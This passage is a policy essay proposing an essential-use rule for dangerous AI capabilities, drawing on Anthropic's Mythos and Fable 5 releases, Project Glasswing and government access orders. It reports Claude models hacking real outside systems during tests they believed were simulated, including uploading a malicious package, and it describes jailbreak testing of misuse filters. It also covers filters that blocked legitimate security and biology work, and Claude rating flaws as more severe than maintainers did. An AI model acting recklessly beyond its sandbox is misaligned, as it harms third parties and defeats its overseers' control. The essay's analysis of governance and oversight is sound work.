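Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit writing. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also calls the model "a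 step up over previous frontier models", with a clear improvement mainly in simulated attacks with many steps.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away a lot of computing for finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same amount of computing. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this claim weakens but does not overturn the case for Mythos Preview.

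A harder test was curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people and other AI tools had already checked heavily. Mythos Preview reported five problems in it, but only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. The results for Firefox were stronger. In a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, although a more thorough search would also have raised the number.

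This result poses a problem for the alternatives criterion. The model's clearest advantage was in writing exploits, which attackers always need but defenders need only sometimes. Much of the defenders' work was finding and repairing flaws, and public models could already do a good part of that. Anthropic reports that in three weeks, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code through Claude Security, a scanning product.

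Defenders use exploits to confirm flaws, and Epoch AI thought the practical benefit of Mythos Preview was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws to fix first. A regulator applying the alternatives criterion might therefore have approved the model for confirming suspected flaws and told partners to search for them with a weaker tool first. There is no sign that Anthropic asked partners to try a weaker tool first.

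### Flaws found and flaws fixed

An exemption for repairing software does little good unless the flaws found are fixed. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects and had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 (about 14 percent). These figures were early, since Anthropic normally gave maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

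The figures for November are in dispute. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reviewed the ledger where Anthropic lists some of its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 reported findings, of which only 7,349 were in the public ledger and 217 were marked "fixed". In the two months since his previous count, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that 4,866 other flaws in the ledger had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

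Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found that Garrity had used the less favourable count of patched findings. Of the 5,087 findings reported to 680 projects, the dashboard lists 629 as patched, whether or not the maintainer answered Anthropic's report. That is about 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for Garrity's 217. Cornelißen's figure is probably the better measure of safety, since a patch protects users even if nobody records it, but it is still low for a programme that was seven months old.

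Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. The Firefox result suggests that these fixes may well be most of the benefit. Outsiders cannot count them, though an inspector reviewing an exemption would want that number first.

The quality of the reports was uneven too. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, counting duplicates as valid, but they had checked only about a sixth of the total. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 more reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

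Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. By October it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, which moves much of the work to them. Some maintainers had asked for everything in bulk, and Anthropic sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports.

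Maintainers will soon have less time to repair flaws as well. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day disclosure window to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The 30-day period begins in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter window makes sense if attackers can soon find the same flaws with their own models, but Anthropic could also publish flaws that an overworked volunteer has not had time to repair.

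Open-source projects were short of people to check reports and write patches, so giving the model to more people who only look for flaws would have done little to help those projects. Society had a greater need for the people who repair software to have access.

### The June release

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model to the public, but it released one a week later. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had gone from giving only a handful of organisations access to releasing a public version in less than three months.

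Anthropic sold the same underlying model under two names. In the public version, Claude Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers examine each request. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told of the switch. Project Glasswing partners could use the other version, Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity filters.

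Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch. Outside testers in a paid programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters for a whole class of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had set the filters to catch many harmless requests too, which blocked some legitimate security work.

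Anthropic had made Opus 4.8 the official substitute, in the terms of the essential-use test, for the stronger model. Most people asking about security or chemistry could do without the stronger model, and those who could not were the natural candidates for an exemption. This is more sensible than a flat refusal, but only someone who knows the work of a particular hospital or laboratory can judge whether the substitute is good enough for it.

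### Three weeks of government control

On Friday 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

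The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but any restriction has to address the problem it raises, because withholding a capability from one product protects nobody if people can get it from many others.

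The order restricted access by nationality, regardless of what users were doing. A German hospital's security team lost access along with a German hobbyist, and every American user lost it too because Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality. An essential-use exemption is meant to let users like the hospital's team keep access.

The government gave priority to need when it relaxed the order. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public until 1 July. The more dangerous version thus came back first because its users had the stronger claim, though only US organisations had regained access to it by the end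 of June.

To satisfy officials, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process, and no such law existed in June.

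OpenAI faced the same pressure. At the administration's request, it limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, with a wider release planned for the following weeks. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its less restricted models, in a two-tier system that Axios compared to Anthropic's. For the GPT-5.6 preview, officials had the final say over individual users, which is closer to a Montreal exemption than anything Anthropic had done in April. However, Montreal's parties decided on exemptions using published criteria and the advice of a technical panel.

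### Applying for access

In August, Anthropic began offering some customers Claude Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can give the model instructions directly. Claude Security customers can instead have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it to write an attack. This is a safer alternative that meets the needs of a company that only wants its software repaired, so under a strict essential-use test that company would no longer have a claim to direct access.

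People whose work does require direct access can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic reorganised into three tiers in October.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
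| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation must give its registration details and confirm that it has certain security controls, which for the upper two tiers include background checks on staff. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access must also prove its standing, for example with a professional accreditation. Every applicant must describe the work. Some activities are forbidden in all tiers, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps records of use to look for abuse.

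These checks mainly establish that applicants are who they say they are and do security work for a living. They test applicants' trustworthiness rather than their need for access. A hospital and a bug hunter working for prize money can both qualify for the lowest tier if they pass the identity check.

The highest tier comes much closer to the essential-use test. Applicants must work on systems of great public importance, but running such a system is not enough. They must also describe what they cannot do with Red Team Access, which applies the alternatives criterion. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. The lower tiers could add a similar requirement, since an applicant who cannot name a task that the public model refuses presumably does not need an exemption.

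Approval has no stated expiry date at any tier. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but users who follow them do not have to show that they still need access. Experience with open-ended permissions under the Montreal Protocol suggests that this is a mistake, particularly because the public models keep improving, so a task that required special access in October may not require it a year later.

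The programme has much broader eligibility than Glasswing did. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can now apply, but they cannot move beyond the lowest tier, however skilled they are. To get Red Team Access, small testing firms need a year-old business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. These are reasonable precautions against criminals, though they also favour established firms.

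Anthropic restricts biology separately. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. Without special training for the task, the new models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

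In June Anthropic said it would soon give a small number of researchers at life science organisations a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on. Likewise, approval for security work does not remove the biology filters. Limiting each permission to one capability is better than giving a trusted organisation access to everything. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement how it would choose the researchers or when their access would end, and most biologists would have to use the weaker model until the programme grew.

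### Harm during authorised tests

Testing a dangerous model before others use it has one of the strongest claims to being a necessary use, but such tests caused harm in 2026. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

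Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly blames the models, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. The company found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these four cases. Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

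These incidents happened because the isolation of the tests failed. Vetting the testers would not have prevented them, because the testers were authorised and had no bad intentions. The Montreal Protocol has a relevant condition, that even an essential use must keep its emissions as low as is economically feasible. The equivalent for a hacking test would be to require the tester to prove, before the test begins, that the model cannot reach the internet. The owners of the outside systems bore some of the risk but had no part in approving the tests.

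### The pause on general release

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

The pause depends on the quality of the filters and involves no judgement about need. That is defensible for a general release, since nobody can assess the needs of hundreds of millions of people individually. But the pause makes the vetted programmes more important, because a security team or laboratory that needs a newer model will have no public version to use instead.

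Anthropic will still use new models itself, but as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. The delay allows time for checks but does not require researchers to show why they need the model. A week before the announcement, Axios had reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping models internal would also shut out the hospitals, utilities and software maintainers that Project Glasswing was meant to protect.

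## How an essential-use rule for AI capabilities would work

An essential-use rule for AI would forbid a listed capability unless an applicant showed that society needs a particular use of it and that no safer alternative would meet that need. No government has written such a rule. The hypothetical rule below combines the Montreal procedure, the European Commission's criteria for chemicals and the access programmes that AI companies already run. None of those sources contains a proposal for such a rule for AI, and the applicants, time limits, user limits and rulings are also invented.

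The rule has seven steps. A regulator lists a capability, and an applicant names the function it wants from that capability. The regulator then tests whether society needs the function, tests the alternatives, attaches conditions, and sets a limit and an end date. Someone also has to choose the regulator, which is easier to discuss once the regulator's tasks are clear.

Three hypothetical applicants illustrate how the rule would work. A hospital group wants a model that can write working attacks on flaws in the group's own software. A vaccine laboratory wants a model that can predict how an influenza virus might change. The owner of a photo app wants to let customers make sexual images of real people.

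### Listing a capability

The Montreal Protocol could list chemicals by name because CFC-11 is the same molecule in every factory. A developer can retrain and rename a model, so a list of restricted AI capabilities has to describe each capability and state the test result that brings a model under the rule. One entry might cover any model that, without human help, turns flaws in widely used programs into working attacks in more than a stated share of trials.

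American courts would require criteria this definite. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how legal challenges could defeat limits on AI. They note that an agency's criteria may not be "arbitrary" or "capricious", so the agency must support each one with evidence and apply it consistently. They also expect AI to advance faster than an agency can research its criteria, so the agency would have to review the list often.

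The entry for pathogens would cover predicting or designing genetic changes that make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. A direct test would involve making the virus, so the regulator would have to rely on indirect ones. Anthropic's June test on the shell of a gene-therapy virus is an example, but shell assembly is the simplest trait of this kind to predict. A model that passes has a relevant skill but may still be far from able to design a dangerous virus. The regulator could restrict useful biology too early if it lists the capability on that evidence, or act too late if it waits for better evidence. Restricting too early is easier to correct, provided that exemptions come quickly.

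For sexual images, the entry should cover only realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person made without that person's consent. Without the consent condition, the need test would also forbid pictures that everyone involved had agreed to, which the EU's ban on nudification apps permits.

A regulator might keep adding entries and never remove any. To guard against this, each entry could lapse after a year unless the regulator published new test results. But an underfunded regulator could miss the deadline and let a sound entry lapse.

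### The function and the need for it

An applicant next describes what the capability is for. The European Commission wants such a description to cover the technical function, the product or service that depends on it, who does the work and how, and who might be exposed. The hospital group would write that it wants working attacks so its engineers can learn which flaws an intruder could use and repair those first. The vaccine laboratory would write that it wants predictions of viral change to help it choose vaccines that will still work next winter. The photo app's maker would write that it wants nude pictures to entertain its customers.

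Under the Commission's guidance, a need can qualify if going without the use would have "unacceptable consequences for the society". Unrepaired hospital systems and failed vaccines would plainly be such consequences. The app fails this test, so the regulator can reject its application without asking whether other software could make the pictures.

An applicant's stated purpose is harder to verify for an AI capability than for a chemical. A committee can take an inhaler apart and see what the propellant does, but attack code written to test a hospital's own systems can be identical to code written for a break-in. The regulator should therefore define the approved use by something it can check, such as a list of systems whose owners have given written permission, or a research protocol that names the viruses.

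The free-speech objection to judgments of need also arises at this step. Mark and Scher think the US First Amendment probably protects what people create with language models. They also cite cases where courts upheld limits on software because of what it does, including nuclear simulation software and files for making untraceable guns. They conclude that courts would probably uphold a system of government approval for releasing models.

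A need test is more open to challenge than a safety approval because it treats some lawful purposes as better than others. Keeping the list of restricted capabilities narrow would reduce this problem. For example, someone writing a thriller about hackers rarely needs a working attack, so they would rarely have to justify their purpose to an official.

### The alternatives

The Commission wants regulators to consider alternatives across the whole market, not only what the applicant uses. But it cites a court ruling under REACH that an alternative must be economically and technically viable, which excludes one that exists only in theory or in the laboratory. A filtered model from a research paper would therefore not count as an alternative in the hospital group's case until someone offered it as a usable product.

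Scanning services already count as alternatives. A service that returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, without letting the customer direct the model, would meet most of the hospital group's need. The group would still need to find out whether an attacker could combine several minor flaws to get through its network. The regulator could require the group to scan first and apply only for what the scan could not settle.

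The vaccine laboratory can sample circulating strains, study single viral proteins, or use a model whose training data left out the most dangerous material, but these methods may be much slower. Anthropic reports that its protein designers worked about ten times as fast on parts of drug design with Claude Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. Those figures concern drugs and come from the company selling the model, but they show that the dispute would be over whether a method that gives the same answer ten times more slowly is an acceptable alternative.

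The Commission accepts weaker performance if society can tolerate it. Society could probably tolerate a slower method for a routine winter vaccine, but not in the first weeks of an outbreak. So the regulator could refuse the laboratory's ordinary request and approve an emergency one in advance, to take effect when health authorities declare an outbreak. The laboratory could complete its checks before then, without time pressure.

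Another developer's unrestricted model would not count as an alternative, because it is no safer. If one is on sale, the regulator has to bring it under the same entry, or the rule would only move customers from one supplier to another.

The photo app failed on need, but someone testing an image model's safeguards might have a good reason to request the same capability and so pass that criterion. The tester would still fail on alternatives, because they could learn almost as much by using photographs of consenting adults or invented faces.

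### Conditions, limits and an end date

The Commission would keep emissions and exposure from an essential use as low as technically and practically possible. For the hospital group, an emission would be attack code escaping the test or a model reaching somebody else's computers. The group's permission should therefore require an isolated network, which an inspector checks before the model runs. It should also require the group to report what it repaired.

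Inspectors need records, but a company may delete them too soon under its ordinary privacy rules. Anthropic stores traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. If a permission lasted six months and only that rule applied, a reviewer at the end would see only the last month of records. Permitted users should have to accept longer storage, although hospitals and laboratories would worry about keeping confidential material on a supplier's servers.

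The Commission also suggests substitution plans, in which a user commits to steps towards an alternative. In its plan, the hospital group might commit to trying each new scanner and name the missing feature, the ability to test combinations of flaws, so that suppliers know what to build.

| Step | Hospital group | Vaccine laboratory | Photo app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed capability | Turning flaws into working attacks | Predicting or designing more dangerous viruses | Intimate images of a real person without consent |
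| Function | Finding the flaws an intruder could use | Choosing vaccines that will keep working | Amusement |
| Need | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alternatives | Scanning meets most of the need | Adequate except in an outbreak | Not considered |
| Conditions | Isolated network, owners' permission, report of repairs | Hosted model, named viruses, review before publication | None |
| Limit | 10 named people, listed systems | 5 named people, one protocol | None |
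| End date | Six months | End of the outbreak, or three months if sooner | None |
| Decision | Approve what scanning cannot do | Approve in advance for emergencies | Refuse |

The periods and numbers of people in the table are guesses at what would be workable, and they could easily prove wrong in practice.

### Who decides

AI companies know the most about their models, but they also profit from releasing them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the June release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The timing does not show that money drove the decision, and the company said it had become more confident in its safeguards. A regulator would have no shares to sell, so its decision would not raise the same doubt about motive.

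Governments can make bad decisions too. The American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June was based on nationality, which has little to do with need. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to leading models.

Officials may have used export controls because they had no better option. Mark and Scher found in 2025 that no American agency had a general power to restrict the release of dangerous models. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration had used for AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defence. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates something of such economic and political weight, so an essential-use rule would need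 its own statute.

Separating technical judgments from policy decisions would help. Under the Montreal Protocol, independent experts laid out options and left policy to governments, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). But the technology panel also recruited people from industry, because the newest findings had not reached the journals. For AI, one body could test models, a technical panel could assess alternatives, and a public official answerable to a legislature could decide whether a capability is needed. Developers would supply evidence and operate the controls, but would have no vote.

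The technical panel would be the hardest part to staff. Most people who understand the newest models work for a few companies and own shares in them, and a panel that excluded these people would know less than the applicants.

### Uses that nobody can name in advance

The uses of a general AI model are harder to list and separate than the uses of a chemical. The same PFAS can be used in frying pans, surgical gowns and fuel pumps, but these uses are distinct, and a regulator can list most of them before deciding anything, though the European proposal missed whole sectors until companies wrote in. People find new uses for a general AI model every day, and a single conversation may move from repairing a program to attacking it.

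The EU's Mercury Regulation offers one way to handle uses that do not exist yet. As the Commission describes it, nobody may sell a new kind of product containing mercury until an assessment shows that the product has significant health or environmental benefits, poses no significant risks and has no practical mercury-free alternative. Regulators therefore do not have to predict new uses, because inventors must submit them for assessment.

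That default would be absurd if applied to a whole AI model, since every new recipe or spreadsheet would need approval. It is more reasonable when it covers only a listed capability. The difficulty is then in the filter that decides whether a request involves that capability. Anthropic said in June that its filters diverted fewer than 5 percent of sessions to a weaker model. At a rate of 5 percent, a service with a million sessions a day would divert 50,000, more than any committee could review. A regulator would therefore have to approve people and programmes of work, and leave individual requests to software, which would make some mistakes.

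A single permission for a security team would be less strict than the Montreal test, under which a delegate could ask why one brand of inhaler needed CFCs when a rival did not. The permission would cover thousands of requests that no official will read, including many that a weaker model could have answered. Auditing a random sample of these requests afterwards would restore some of the strictness.

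### What a limit would count

The Montreal Protocol adds up different gases by weighting each one for the damage it does:

controlled amount = (tonnes of gas A × weight of A) + (tonnes of gas B × weight of B) + …

A tonne of halon 1301 counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. Governments could negotiate over a single total because these weights depend on the molecule and not on who uses it.

A model's output can't be measured this way. A regulator could count tokens, but a few hundred tokens of attack code may do more damage than a million tokens of harmless debugging. The weight given to the code would depend on who received it and what they did next. Computing power is easier to measure, and Scher and colleagues would use it to limit training worldwide. That restrains how capable models become, but it doesn't determine how much of an existing capability the hospital group may use.

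Counting people is probably the best of the poor options. The risk grows with the number of users, and a company running a hosted model can close an eleventh account when a permission allows ten. The count is less useful if each person can run hundreds of automated agents, so the permission should also limit how many agents run at once.

Setting the first limit too loosely would matter more here than in other fields, because the first clear sign that an AI regulator had given too many people access might be an attack. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) reports that the EU issued too many carbon permits at first and that their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. They could correct the mistake because they could measure emissions.

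Cheating would also be harder to notice, because a stolen or secretly trained model doesn't leave a trace in the air as a banned gas does. In 2018 scientists reported a rise in emissions of CFC-11, long after the treaty had banned it, and campaigners later traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China.

The two fields look alike only in having few suppliers. The Stimson Center cites one count of about 15 companies that made ozone-depleting substances when the treaty began. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could identify them all. This similarity ends if one of those companies publishes its model's weights, because everyone who downloads them becomes a supplier.

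### Downloadable copies and hosted access

Published weights may resemble a persistent chemical, but a model that stays on its developer's servers is still contained, and the developer can disable it faster than anyone has removed a chemical from the environment. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer.

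Hosted access is only partly reversible, and becomes less so the longer it lasts. Withdrawing it ends future use but does not recover what users have already obtained. An attack program still works after the model that generated it goes offline, and a virologist still knows what a model predicted. Competitors can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this and warns that the resulting models could be released without proper safeguards.

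Under the constructed rule, a regulator would grant exemptions only for hosted models and refuse any that required publishing the weights of a model with a listed capability. This would hurt universities, which often need the weights to study how a model works, and small companies that cannot afford a leading developer's prices.

Hospitals also object that if they depend on a supplier abroad, a foreign government's decision can cut off their security tools, as happened in June. A private copy of the model inside the hospital would be safe from such an order but much easier to steal. As a compromise, a regulator could allow a copy on locked hardware in a supervised data centre in the hospital's own country. This would cost more than ordinary hosting, and a theft from any of these sites would be as irreversible as a theft from the developer.

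### Need created by attackers

Hospitals may need a model that writes attacks because criminals have one or soon will, whereas asthma patients' need for CFCs never depended on anyone else having them. The hospitals' need comes from the hazard itself, so the case for an exemption looks stronger as the capability becomes more dangerous.

A rough calculation shows when that case is sound. Let q be the probability that attackers get the capability from some other source while the permission lasts, and let B be the damage that defenders could prevent if they do. Let d be the probability that the permission itself leaks the capability to attackers, and let L be the damage if they would not otherwise have had it. On average, the permission does more good than harm when

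q × B > (1 − q) × d × L.

Suppose a leak has a 5 percent chance of happening and would do ten times the damage that defenders could prevent. The permission is then worth granting if q is above one third. If the leak would do a hundred times the damage that defenders could prevent, q has to be above five sixths. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the good that defenders do by repairing flaws that attackers would have found without AI. But it does show why anyone who argues that "attackers will have it anyway" has to say when. The argument is much stronger if rival developers are six months behind than if they are five years behind.

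The argument also depends on whether defenders use the same capability as attackers. In software they often do, and a repair can reach millions of computers in days. With pathogens, B is much smaller. Knowing how a virus could become more dangerous may help a laboratory choose a vaccine, but people still have to make, test and inject it. Anderljung and Hazell use the example of nuclear weapons to make the general point that restricting access deserves more consideration where defence is difficult. For faked sexual images, B is close to zero, because being able to make them does not protect the people they depict.

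The need for CFC inhalers faded once patients had substitutes that worked, but this kind of need persists because criminals have no reason to switch to a safer model when a hospital does. If the regulator asked only whether the threat continued, it would renew every permission indefinitely. At renewal, it should ask what the group has repaired and whether a safer tool would now give the same protection.

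Governments could make the same argument about each other. The Commission's list of critical purposes includes defence against "conventional, non-conventional and hybrid threats", and the defence ministries of two rival states could each say truthfully that they need an attacking capability because the other state has one. Both requests would pass an essential-use test, and each approval would strengthen the other side's next application. Only an agreement that limits both states could remove that need, and a national regulator cannot make such an agreement.

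### Regulatory time and technical time

| Process | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation of the PFAS restriction | Notice of intent, July 2021 | Final opinion, 19 November 2026 | About 5 years and 4 months |
| Montreal exemption | Nomination by 31 January | Parties' annual meeting | Usually 9 to 11 months |
| Ordinary American rule | Draft sent for White House review | End of the final review | About 7 to 8 months |
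| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | Filtered general release, 9 June 2026 | 63 days |

The European evaluation, as dated by Blue Frog Scientific, took about 30 times as long as the time between Anthropic's two releases. At that pace, a regulator that started assessing a capability when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would still be assessing it.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. European officials were judging thousands of chemicals in 23 sectors, whereas Anthropic was deciding about its own product. The June release also kept the restriction on hacking, so an essential-use regulator would not have had to rule on every use in 63 days. It would still have had the demanding task of checking that the filters worked.

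The American figure adds up the time limits that Mark and Scher give for a significant rule. The White House budget office may take 90 days to review the draft, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review may take another 90 days, for a total of seven to eight months. Complex rules can need 180 days of comments, which brings the total to about a year. These totals exclude the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, so an agency that proposed a rule on the day the model was announced might have finished as other developers caught up.

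A regulator that wants standard information from ten or more companies needs further approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 with the budget office's 60-day review. Getting an application form approved could therefore take longer than Anthropic spent preparing its general release. Mark and Scher call the delay unacceptable for licensing AI and want Congress to grant exceptions.

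### Faster procedures and their costs

Default expiry means that a permission ends on its stated date unless the user shows that they still need it. This especially suits AI, because the public model may be able to do the permitted work six months later. But it would require many decisions. About 200 organisations had access through Project Glasswing in early June, so six-month permissions would have required about 400 decisions a year. If 100,000 organisations qualified, the regulator would have to make 200,000 a year, or roughly 800 every working day. It would have to cover routine defensive work with a general permission and individually review only the most dangerous requests.

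Expiry is also hard on users who build their work around a model. The law firm Steptoe took the June withdrawal as a warning to anyone who relies on a single tool for critical work. That withdrawal was sudden and had no stated end, though Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reported that access had returned worldwide within three weeks. An expiry date known months ahead is easier to plan for, and a hospital, for example, could keep a weaker model ready. If the regulator is late with a renewal, one short extension would be fair to the user, but unlimited extensions would reward applicants for overwhelming the regulator with paperwork.

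Provisional listing would restrict a capability as soon as tests showed serious danger, with the full procedure to follow. Under the constructed rule, the entry would lapse after 90 days unless the regulator had published its evidence. American law could allow this, because an agency can skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 Government Accountability Office survey, which found that agencies had issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. Courts accepted the exception for a 2003 security rule on pilots' licences, but they read it narrowly. A judge blocked the pandemic mask mandate on public transport partly because the health agency had misused the exception.

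Under a provisional listing, people lose useful tools on thin evidence. A fast exemption, like the Montreal secretariat's emergency approvals, would limit the damage. Hospitals and other users with an obvious need could keep access for the 90 days and file the full application later. That works only if the developer can tell its users apart, which Anthropic could not do in June. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Checks on identity and occupation would serve an essential-use rule better, but they would end anonymous use of the strongest models.

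Group listing would restrict a family of capabilities in any model, present or future. It would stop developers from avoiding the restriction through small changes, as chemical companies did when they replaced one PFAS with another. It would also restrict harmless members of the group. For example, Anthropic's June filters diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, and the company said it preferred overly broad safeguards to a later release. Biologists with no interest in dangerous viruses got worse answers as a result.

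A regulator could combine the two kinds of listing by starting with a broad provisional group and removing the harmless parts as test results came in. But once the group is in force, nobody has much reason to finish narrowing it. An end date would put the burden of further work on the regulator, because the broad listing would expire if it did nothing. The biologists would then get their tools back, but anyone who wanted the dangerous part of the group would get access too, so the regulator would need to define and list that part separately before then.

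## Rival ways of limiting dangerous capabilities

Judging need is slow and difficult, so an essential-use rule is worthwhile only if simpler rules would do worse. Most rules researchers and legislators have proposed for dangerous AI either leave out need or count it as one benefit among many.

### Limits on estimated risk

The most direct way to limit a danger is to decide how much of it to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage. Other industries already set such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

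Instead, AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are test results that trigger extra safeguards. A company could easily set its threshold for hacking at a much riskier level than its threshold for biology without noticing. Estimating the risk at both thresholds in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the mismatch. Setting a limit on estimated risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate for a finished model.

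Risk thresholds depend on risk estimates, which are unreliable because there are few past accidents to learn from, nobody fully understands why AI systems fail, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues accept that this is the main limitation. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

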